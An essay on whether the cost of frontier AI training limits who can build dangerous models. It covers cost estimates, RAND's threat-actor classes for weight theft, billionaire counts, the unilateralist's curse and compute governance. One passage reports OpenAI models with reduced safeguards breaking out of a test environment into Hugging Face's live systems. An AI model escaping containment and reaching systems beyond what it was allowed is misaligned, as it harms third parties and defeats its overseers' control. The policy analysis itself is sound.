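# Wealthy individuals and private companies as funders of frontier AI training

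## What frontier training costs and what counts as a threat actor

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build nearly all of them because training one takes an enormous amount of compute, or computing work, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) or chip-hours. By 2025 the compute for one training run cost about half a billion dollars. Writers on AI policy often find that price somewhat reassuring, because the terrorists and criminals most likely to want a model that could help them make a biological weapon or break into a power grid cannot pay to train one. The cost barrier is the claim that price keeps most malicious actors from building frontier models themselves.

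In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield expected training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions. A run on the scale he thought possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of power, roughly what a city of a million people uses. He argued that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise that much money, so governing frontier training would mean governing the largest technology companies and their partners. He said the argument would weaken if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

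Belfield lists the richest companies and states as payers for frontier training, and names no individuals. But some companies are controlled by one owner. The usual example is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which now operates as SpaceXAI. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks what goes into AI development, counted it among the five labs at the frontier of compute in late 2025, probably in fifth place. Whether price keeps dangerous models out of the wrong hands depends on how much training actually costs, which is less obvious than the headline figures suggest, and on who counts as a threat actor.

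### The parts of the bill

People use "the cost of training a model" for sums that differ by a factor of ten. Headline figures usually refer to the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer pays for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate), ideas that fail, and full models that it never releases.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. One company in one year is limited evidence, but they could repeat the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their spending. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million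 in R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

The prospectuses give the total. The cost of the final runs has to come from an estimate, and the formula behind it is worth seeing because most published training costs rest on something like it:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. The H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market, peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP on H800s needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $25 million at $2.25 an hour. Denain and Wu use ranges of 15% to 35% for pre-training utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 for the hourly price. Across those ranges, the same run could cost anywhere from $12 million to $56 million. So even when a developer publishes the exact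 FLOP count, an outsider knows the dollar cost only to within a factor of four or five.

They also caution that their ratios compare spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

Those totals count only compute, so staff costs are extra. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) adds up the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, Meta's replica of it, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–67% of the cost, research staff 29–49% including equity, and energy 2–6%. The staff share matters for a wealthy newcomer because experienced researchers can decline an offer, while chips are sold at a list price.

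There are two ways to estimate the hardware cost of a training run, which uses a cluster of thousands of linked chips. The rental method multiplies chip-hours by what a cloud provider would charge. The amortised method assumes that the developer owns the chips and counts only the part of their useful life that the run uses up, plus power. Cottier and colleagues found that rental estimates are about twice as high on average. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, quotes figures from Stanford's AI Index of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. These are rental estimates, so the amortised cost of those runs was probably much lower.

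Neither method gives the sum a buyer needs up front. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, partly on a consultancy's figures. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Renting replaces the capital cost with a monthly bill, which can also be large. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), xAI has leased all of Colossus 1, its first big data centre in Memphis, to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. The site holds over 200,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for training.

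Whether a developer buys or rents its computing hardware affects who can fund frontier training. A buyer needs billions of dollars before the first run, but later runs on the same hardware cost mainly electricity and wages. A renter needs only enough money for the run itself, but must also find a compute provider willing to host it.

### One run worked through: Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million H100-hours, that is, the work of 246 million Nvidia H100 chips for one hour each. Spread over 200,000 chips running without a break, that is about 51 days.

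Epoch priced those hours by both methods and got a median of $490 million each time. For the rental method, it used a market rate of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. For the amortised method, it estimated how quickly better chips make the old ones obsolete, charged the run for its portion of that period, and added the cost of power. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Switches and other equipment roughly double that, cooling and power conversion add another 20%, and a cluster in training averages about three quarters of its peak draw. Over 246 million H100-hours, the run therefore used about 310 gigawatt-hours, which cost between $25 million and $62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

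Both methods start from the same 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement supports the price per hour but not the number of hours. That number is based on what xAI disclosed about Grok 3, the previous model, and on assumptions about how much further xAI scaled up for Grok 4. Epoch warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant.

The hourly price can also vary. At the rate that Matsuoka reports for Colossus 1, 51 days on the whole site would cost a tenant about $2.1 billion, more than four times Epoch's figure. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the lease covers a complete working site, its chips may not all be H100s, and Matsuoka describes a severe rise in memory prices during 2026 that made all AI hardware more expensive. Still, the comparison shows how much the cost of Grok 4 depends on whether the trainer already owned the chips.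 An owner could repeat the run for the cost of power and wages, but would give up the rent that the cluster would otherwise have earned.

Even if the $490 million figure is accurate, it covers only one run. It excludes earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries, and the rest of the chips' useful life, which xAI had to buy along with the 51 days. There is no published split between xAI's final runs and its other research compute, but ratios from Denain and Wu allow a rough estimate. If Grok 4's final run took the same share of research compute as OpenAI's did in 2024, the programme behind it cost about $5.1 billion in compute. With MiniMax's share, the figure is about $2.2 billion. Both estimates rely on other companies' ratios, so xAI's actual total spending may differ.

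One reason to lean towards the lower figure for a latecomer is that it can read the leaders' papers, train on their models' outputs and skip experiments that others have already run, so its final run should take a larger share of its budget. Denain and Wu found this pattern in MiniMax, whose share is about twice OpenAI's, but not in Z.ai. Most of the gap between MiniMax and OpenAI comes from one family of video models. Without those models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, though Denain and Wu treat that as a lower bound. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars.

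Anthropic's filing to go public provides better data on one programme for 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. The split is an estimate because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between tasks, and it somewhat overstates research because "internal use" includes employees running Claude models for ordinary work. Even so, the six-month figure is about twelve times the Grok 4 estimate.

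Few companies could pay this out of their own income. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in that half-year and still made an operating loss. Amazon and Google invest in the company and, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, 2026). The largest labs are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. That is well beyond their current profits, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that it may also be beyond what they can raise themselves.

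### How fast the price rises

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. The amortised cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The estimate based on rental prices was 2.6. If that growth continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

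Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a steeper rate in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence survey reviewed with help from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They estimate that costs have risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and project that single runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. They put current runs at about $500 million in compute alone and the next generation at $1–10 billion. Over three years, a rate of 2.4 multiplies the cost by about 14, while a rate of 3.5 multiplies it by about 43.

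Forecasts of training costs for 2026 have tended to be too high. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts the cost of GPT-3 at $4–5 million in 2020 and GPT-4 at $60–100 million in 2023, and repeats an earlier projection of $1 billion in 2025 and $5–10 billion by 2026. Grok 4, a 2025 model, cost half the amount projected for that year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the most expensive run in Epoch's database as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, after inflation. That is about a doubling each year, slower than both the 2020–2023 rise and the projection, and the record is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

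That record is probably too low. Epoch can price only runs whose size it can estimate, and Bengio and colleagues complain that the public knows little about how companies develop most of the advanced models. Matsuoka models the economics instead of counting disclosed runs and gets a higher number, about $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026 and $18–38 billion by 2030. This assumes that compute per run grows 2.5 times a year while the cost of each unit of compute falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% if the memory shortage persists. The cost of a run therefore grows about 1.9 or 2.25 times a year, depending on which rate holds. In the same model, the cost of matching the previous frontier falls towards $5 million. Woodward and Rogoyski expect $1–3 billion per model by late 2027.

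Together, these figures suggest that a frontier run in late 2026 costs between the high hundreds of millions of dollars and $1.5 billion, and that the research programme behind it costs several times as much. The range is wide mostly because developers keep so much secret, and all of these figures are estimates.

The annual cost of staying at the frontier has been rising faster than any of these single-run trends. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those totals include the cost of serving customers as well as research. Even so, a person or firm that could afford one frontier run in 2026 might not be able to afford the next three.

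### What makes a threat actor

A threat actor is a person or organisation that could cause serious harm, and is described by its capability, intent and opportunity. These resemble the means, motive and opportunity of a criminal case, but they concern what someone could do in the future. Calling a party a threat actor in this sense does not accuse it of anything. Similarly, a government planning against a neighbour's army counts its tanks before it knows what the neighbour wants.

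For frontier AI, capability means having the money, chips, electricity and skilled staff to train a dangerous model, or a way to obtain an existing one. Opportunity is the chance to use that capability: a supplier who will sell the chips, a site with enough electricity, and nobody both able and willing to intervene. Intent is what the actor wants, and it is the hardest of the three for an outsider to establish.

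In this section, intent belongs to people and organisations, not software. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company took to be a sealed test environment, had broken out and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the press described the models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this shifts responsibility from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. By their account, nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. A company with capability and opportunity can therefore do serious harm through carelessness, so a threat-actor test based only on malice would miss part of the problem.

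The best-known ranking of threat actors in AI comes from a RAND study of how to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and scored how feasible each would be for attackers of different strength. For the scoring, they sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources and abilities behind them.

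OC1 covers amateur attempts, and OC2 covers professionals who attack opportunistically. OC3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, a class in which RAND includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. OC4 covers routine operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly state intelligence and military services. OC5 covers rare, top-priority operations by such states, each with a dedicated team that tailors its research to one target. Each class includes all the abilities of those below it. RAND stresses that the boundaries are points on a continuum and that the class titles only illustrate who might fall where.

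RAND defines five security levels, each meant to stop the matching class of attacker. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company met the level that would likely stop a crime syndicate or an insider, let alone a state.

A wealthy owner who trains a model fits badly into this scheme. RAND treated the company as the thing to defend and asked who could break in and take the weights, but the owner already has them. The closest match is the insider, and the experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. But security teams build insider controls to restrain employees on the company's behalf, so those controls are of little use against its owner.

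RAND's scale also measures the ability to carry out attacks, which is the wrong kind of strength for this purpose. It combines funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure into a single ranking. On funding alone, a frontier developer would rank near the top. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends around $400–800 million on cyber operations, and Epoch's figure for one Grok 4 run is within that range. But a firm that can fund and train a frontier model may have only ordinary espionage skills. RAND's general idea still applies, which is that resources limit what an actor can attempt and that planners can estimate this limit without knowing the actor's intentions.

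RAND could leave intent out because its study assumes that every attacker wants to steal the weights. The scores account for willingness only by considering whether an attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk of the attempt. This approach works for thieves, but it doesn't help assess an actor who buys chips legally, trains a model openly and has purposes that outsiders cannot confirm.

Of the three parts of the definition, the cost barrier limits only capability, specifically the capability to build a model. Theft avoids the barrier, since someone who steals weights needs only enough hardware to run the model. RAND put that running cost, for a model of GPT-4's generation, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The barrier works well against terrorists and criminals who want to build their own model, because the groups with the clearest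 intent to do mass harm have nowhere near a billion dollars to spend on compute. It would not stop a group with the same intent and enough money.

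## The case that wealthy owners and private firms are a neglected threat

The cost barrier does nothing to separate the careful from the reckless among people who can pay. The case for treating wealthy owners and private firms as threat actors starts there and has four steps:

1. Frontier training costs so much that terrorists and criminals cannot pay for it.
2. Some individuals and private companies can pay for it.
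3. The ability to pay is no evidence that the payer means well or takes care.
4. So among those who can pay, the line between safe and unsafe hands has to follow the payer's intent and whatever outside oversight they are under.

The word "neglected" adds a separate claim, which is that people who plan for AI misuse have mostly left such payers off their lists.

There is good evidence that terrorists are short of money. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes a standard way to describe people who might misuse AI and collects figures on what violent groups have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 money. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of Grok 4 cost $490 million, more than 500 times as much.

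The main exception is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Its sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 money, a seventh of the cost of the Grok 4 training run. So a group can have both a large budget and a wish to kill many people, although one cult is weak evidence of how often that happens.

Wealth is some evidence against an intent to cause mass harm, because a billionaire has property, a reputation and a place in society to lose, and most people who get rich through business show no sign of wanting mass murder. The claim that ability to pay is no evidence of good intent is therefore too strong. Wealth is much weaker evidence of caution, though, and the Hugging Face break-in did not require malice. The argument is more convincing about rich people who misjudge a risk than about those who want a catastrophe.

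### Who developers say they worry about

Most large AI developers now publish a frontier safety policy, which states which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Zhang read the policies of the twelve developers that had one on 21 April 2026 and copied every phrase that described a threat actor in connection with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Most of the actors the companies describe are people with modest skills. Amazon worries about "a non-subject matter expert" and Anthropic about people with an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI lists novices, terrorists and professional hackers. Google DeepMind mentions "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattacks. Magic, a small developer of coding models, is the most specific. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in compute trying to break critical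 infrastructure. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor at all. None of the phrases Zhang collected mentions a wealthy individual, a company owner or a rival developer.

A few of the phrases companies use are broad enough to include a wealthy owner or private firm. OpenAI refers to "unilateral actors" in its section on cyberattacks, Meta to "a group with extensive resources" and Microsoft to "a well-resourced and expert actor". Zhang complains that companies rarely explain such labels, so a reader can't tell whether "well-resourced" means $1 million or $1 billion.

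A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, describes a well-resourced team that might use a model to develop a new biological weapon as, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and the help of recent PhDs from top universities. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. A team that could train its own frontier model would have a hundred to a thousand times as much money.

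Zhang's scheme has the same limit. It grades actors on technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The top grade for money begins at $10 million, and Zhang labels it "nation-state and near-state-level". Aum Shinrikyo, a government weapons laboratory and a company training a frontier model all fall in that grade. Zhang calls it a preliminary attempt because there is little data on operations that expensive. Like RAND's classes, the scheme measures only capacity and assumes harmful intent.

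This shows less neglect than it first appears to. Companies write these policies to decide how to protect their own models, so they consider who might misuse a model through the product or steal its weights. Someone who trains a separate model does neither. RAND left owners out of its five classes of attacker for much the same reason. Lawmakers have also paid attention to wealthy developers without calling them threat actors. Zhang notes that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk, and that the EU's AI Act imposes similar documentation duties. There does seem to be a real gap in threat modelling, the work of listing who could do harm and how.

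Some lists of threats come close to including wealthy owners and private firms. STIX 2.1, a common format that cybersecurity analysts use to share reports on attackers, has twelve types of threat actor. One is "competitor", but it means a business rival that breaks into a company's systems for commercial advantage. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an account of what AI executives fear most, the person who might design a new pathogen is either state-sponsored or "a well-resourced individual", but that individual uses somebody else's model.

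Anthropic's policy comes closest, in a table of what the whole industry should do as models become more capable. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts, the table bases the right level of security on the strongest plausible "threat actors that are not bound by a credible governance regime". For models that could automate large teams of researchers, it adds that actors under such a regime need not count "as threats to each other's model weights", which implies that developers outside the regime might. The table identifies threats by whether they are under credible oversight, not by their wealth, as the four-step argument also concludes.

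The table also recommends controls that would stop even malicious insiders with the most access from using a model to cause a catastrophe, and that cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This treats the head of a developer as someone who might misuse its models, a concern that writers on AI-assisted coups take much further. But Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was then applying, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that they added little to the risk. The wording on rival developers is also narrow, covering those that steal weights but not those that train an equally dangerous model with their own money.

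### How many people could pay

Nobody publishes a list of people who could fund a frontier model, but lists of the very rich allow a rough count. Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires in 2026, 20 of them with more than $100 billion, according to Outlook Business' *From Elon Musk to Mukesh Ambani* (2026). Estimating how many could fund a frontier model also requires assuming what the programme would cost and what share of a fortune its owner would spend on it.

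Take $5 billion for the programme, which is near the top of the range implied for Grok 4 once experiments and failed runs are included. Suppose that the owner would spend a fifth of their wealth. The owner then needs a fortune of $25 billion. Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of people above a given level falls by a constant factor each time the level doubles. A curve through the two Forbes counts gives

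number of people above W = 3,428 × W^(−1.117)

with W in billions of dollars. At W = 25 this comes to about 94 people. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Cost of the programme | Owner spends 10% | Owner spends 20% | Owner spends 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion (one run, on rented chips) | about 570 | about 1,230 | 3,428 |
| $5 billion | about 43 | about 94 | about 260 |
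| $20 billion | 5 | 20 | about 56 |

The amount in the last row is roughly what Anthropic would spend on compute in six months at its rate for the third quarter of 2026. The figures 3,428, 20 and 5 are direct counts, and the count of five people above $200 billion comes from the ranking in Scripps News' *Forbes 2026 World's Billionaires list is here* (2026). The other figures come from the curve, which predicts nine people above $200 billion and so is unreliable at the very top. The estimates in the middle of the table lie between two known counts and are probably more accurate.

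The fraction of a fortune that an owner could spend is a guess. These fortunes are mostly shares, and an owner who sold a fifth of them quickly would push the price down and lose some control of the company. Share prices can also change a fortune faster than any spending would. City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's fortune rose by half a trillion dollars in a year to $839 billion, largely because Tesla and SpaceX became more valuable. With 20% of that, Musk alone could pay for more than thirty $5 billion programmes.

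Some of the people counted in the table are already in the AI business. Of the eight largest fortunes on the list, only Bernard Arnault's comes from outside technology. The others belong to Musk, Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Their companies train frontier models, rent out the computers or make the chips. There are therefore fewer possible newcomers than people who could pay, especially in the bottom row.

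However, the table leaves out companies and anyone who raises money from other people. A founder with no fortune can raise $5 billion if enough investors agree, and five people with $5 billion each could together fund as much as one person with $25 billion. An owner who pays alone has fewer people to convince, because investors can refuse or ask questions.

The count would also fall next year if the cost of a programme grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues found for single runs. An owner spending a fifth of their wealth would then need a fortune of $60 billion, which about 35 people on the 2026 list have. Fortunes are growing too. Between 2025 and 2026 the number of billionaires rose by 13% and the number of people with more than $100 billion rose by a third. Growth at those rates would raise the 35 to between 40 and 47, about half of 94.

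That decline applies to staying at the frontier, but a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill in biology to help make a weapon, gets cheaper to reach each year. A person who could not afford the best model of 2028 might easily afford a copy of the best model of 2026. Which trend matters more depends on whether defences improve as fast as old capabilities get cheaper.

### Why the number of funders matters

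Sometimes several people can each take a step that would affect everyone, without the others' consent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that in this situation someone will take a harmful step too often, even if all of them care only about the common good. Each person estimates the step's value with some error. Most will recognize a harmful step as harmful, but it takes only one person who overestimates its value by enough to go ahead, and this becomes likelier the more people there are. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

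One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859, believing that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The mathematics is short. Let V be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step is harmful, and let each person's error d come independently from a distribution whose cumulative function is F. A person acts if V + d is greater than zero. The probability of that is p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of n people acts is

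P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person independently has a 1% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 9.6% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of a hundred. It is 61% for the 94 people who could fund a $5 billion programme, and 4.9% for the five who could fund a $20 billion programme with a tenth of their wealth.

In Bostrom and colleagues' example, errors in judging a step's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of judging the step worth taking, and among four people the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. If each person's chance is only 1%, the true value is about −2.3, so the harm is more than twice the size of a typical error in judging it. A large enough group will contain someone who misjudges even a fairly obvious danger.

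Nobody has measured p for wealthy people and frontier AI. With 94 people, P is 9% if p is 0.1% and 99% if p is 5%. The formula is no use as a forecast because it can give almost any result, depending on the p chosen. It does support the claim that the number of capable actors matters even when each is very likely to behave well.

The formula also assumes that funders' judgments are independent, and those of wealthy funders are not. They read the same research, hire from the same few laboratories and buy chips from the same suppliers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that nine times out of ten the danger is so plain that nobody would take the step, and that one time in ten everyone sees the same misleading evidence and each person has a 10% chance of acting. Each person's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that someone acts is 6.5% with ten people and only 10% with a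 hundred. Because of shared errors, a long list of funders is much less alarming than the formula suggests.

Rivalry between funders also makes things worse, because a funder who expects a rival to go ahead may decide that holding back achieves nothing. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. This set off the British bomb programme. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

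Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, describes the same pressure in AI in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He argues that pushing AI forward too fast could cause a catastrophe, but going too slowly could let someone less cautious cause one. He hopes that cautious actors will together have enough power at any given time to contain the incautious ones, by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by preventing the worst harm from those systems. That requires the cautious actors to stay ahead, so a reckless developer gives everyone else a reason to hurry.

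Anthropic gives almost the same reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The company now says that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet. A well-funded entrant could therefore do damage by giving its rivals a reason to relax their own rules, even if it never trained the most dangerous model. But any developer can use this reasoning, since almost none think of themselves as the incautious one.

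The people who train frontier models are a self-selected group who already thought it was a good idea. Bostrom and colleagues notice this problem when they consider settling such disputes by a vote among everyone capable of acting, since some people are incapable only because they had already decided against acting and so never acquired the means. Perhaps a handful of the 94 people who could pay ever will, but their average p is probably well above that of the people who stayed out, so they can be as dangerous as a much larger group with a low p.

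Another mismatch is that the model treats the value of the step as the same whoever takes it. That was true of Austin's rabbits, but it may not be true of a frontier model, because the harm depends partly on the developer's safeguards and on who controls the model afterwards.

### Whether acting alone is usually bad

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection to their own view, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who acted against the judgment of their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that a push towards acting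 alone happened to help. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats this passage as a concession that the historical record does not support the theory.

The objection is somewhat persuasive for AI, because a new entrant can also break up a small group of powerful companies. It is less persuasive when a mistake cannot be reversed. Ellsberg's leak did good by informing the public. If he had been wrong, the damage would probably have been limited, whereas the harm from a model that helped someone start a pandemic could not be undone.

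People who know about the curse can also correct for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects any group of agents, however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues agree that a rational agent would demand stronger evidence before acting. In their example, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only if they estimate the step's value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. Agents can also defer to existing law or hold a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

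These remedies work for people who want the common good and realise that others face the same choice, but they do little about an owner who wants profit or prestige, or who is confident that their judgment is better than everyone else's. Microbiologists in 1974 also belonged to one profession and depended on one another's good opinion, which is less true of billionaires.

### Greenfinger

Climate policy has had a version of this debate for longer. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, such as by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2008 the policy scholar David Victor coined "Greenfinger" for a "self-appointed protector of the planet" who might pay for a large and risky climate scheme and do serious harm by accident. Bostrom and colleagues use a similar case with countries instead of a billionaire. Twenty could each release the particles,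 nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead.

Greenfinger is a useful comparison because the character is rich and well-meaning, and needs nobody's permission. Rich people have since taken an interest in solar geoengineering. Thompson (2023), in *Solar Geoengineering Could Become the “New Form of Denial”*, reports that George Soros announced his support for blocking sunlight over the Arctic, and that Bill Gates and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put millions of dollars into various projects. But Luke Iseman, the best-known person to go ahead alone, is not a billionaire. Miller, in *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, describes how Iseman's start-up, Make Sunsets, began launching balloons in April 2022 despite heavy criticism. Miller expects many atmospheric scientists to call this dangerous and thinks they are probably right.

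No one has yet become a Greenfinger on the scale that Victor imagined, even though several people could afford to try. This should lower the estimate of p for rich people in general. Iseman's case suggests that lone actors are distinguished by their willingness to ignore disapproval, which can't be inferred from wealth.

The comparison is less reassuring about AI because the motives differ. It is uncertain whether anyone can make money by cooling the planet, although Miller finds firms investing in the hope of doing so. Frontier AI already has paying customers, so a rich person can have an ordinary commercial reason to fund frontier training, without wanting to save or harm the world. That motive is much more common than Greenfinger's.

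## The case that cost and scale still keep this group small and governable

It is hard to train a frontier model in secret, because the owner has to buy or rent an enormous number of chips and then house, power and cool them, and the chip makers, builders and power suppliers will know about it. Many people who work on AI policy therefore think that owners' intentions matter less than the previous argument implies. If governments can see every project on this scale and cut off its chips, they don't need to guess which owners are reckless.

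Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard version of this argument. Belfield is one of the main authors. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other inputs:

- Compute is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that uses a great deal of power.
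- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip.
- It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure the operations they perform.
- Its supply is concentrated, because a handful of companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the chips, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss measures including an international chip registry, reports from cloud providers on large training runs, and controls that would require several parties to approve a risky run. They disagree about which measures would be desirable, and some of the measures would need basic research first.

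The approach is attractive for dealing with wealthy owners mainly because none of the four properties depends on what the buyer wants. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, so those two governments could in principle regulate most of it.

### Counting the cooling at Colossus 2

xAI's second big data centre in Memphis is a good test of detectability because its owner made a specific claim that outsiders could check. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt-scale cluster for training AI, and that it would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Within days Epoch AI disagreed. Satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt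 capacity* reported. Epoch said that this was too little to run the advertised 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter.

The method works because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, its size and its number of fans. They count the units in an image and calculate

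IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computers use, excluding cooling and power conversion. Epoch believes that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Musk's claim was off by much more than that. SpaceX, which now owns the business, said in the filing for its stock market listing that the site's first 110,000 processors drew about 210 megawatts. At that rate 550,000 would need more than a gigawatt of cooling, three times what Epoch saw. Outside estimates for the first phase were similar even before SpaceX published its figure. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 chillers on 22 August 2025, enough for roughly 200 megawatts, and Epoch counted 121 in September.

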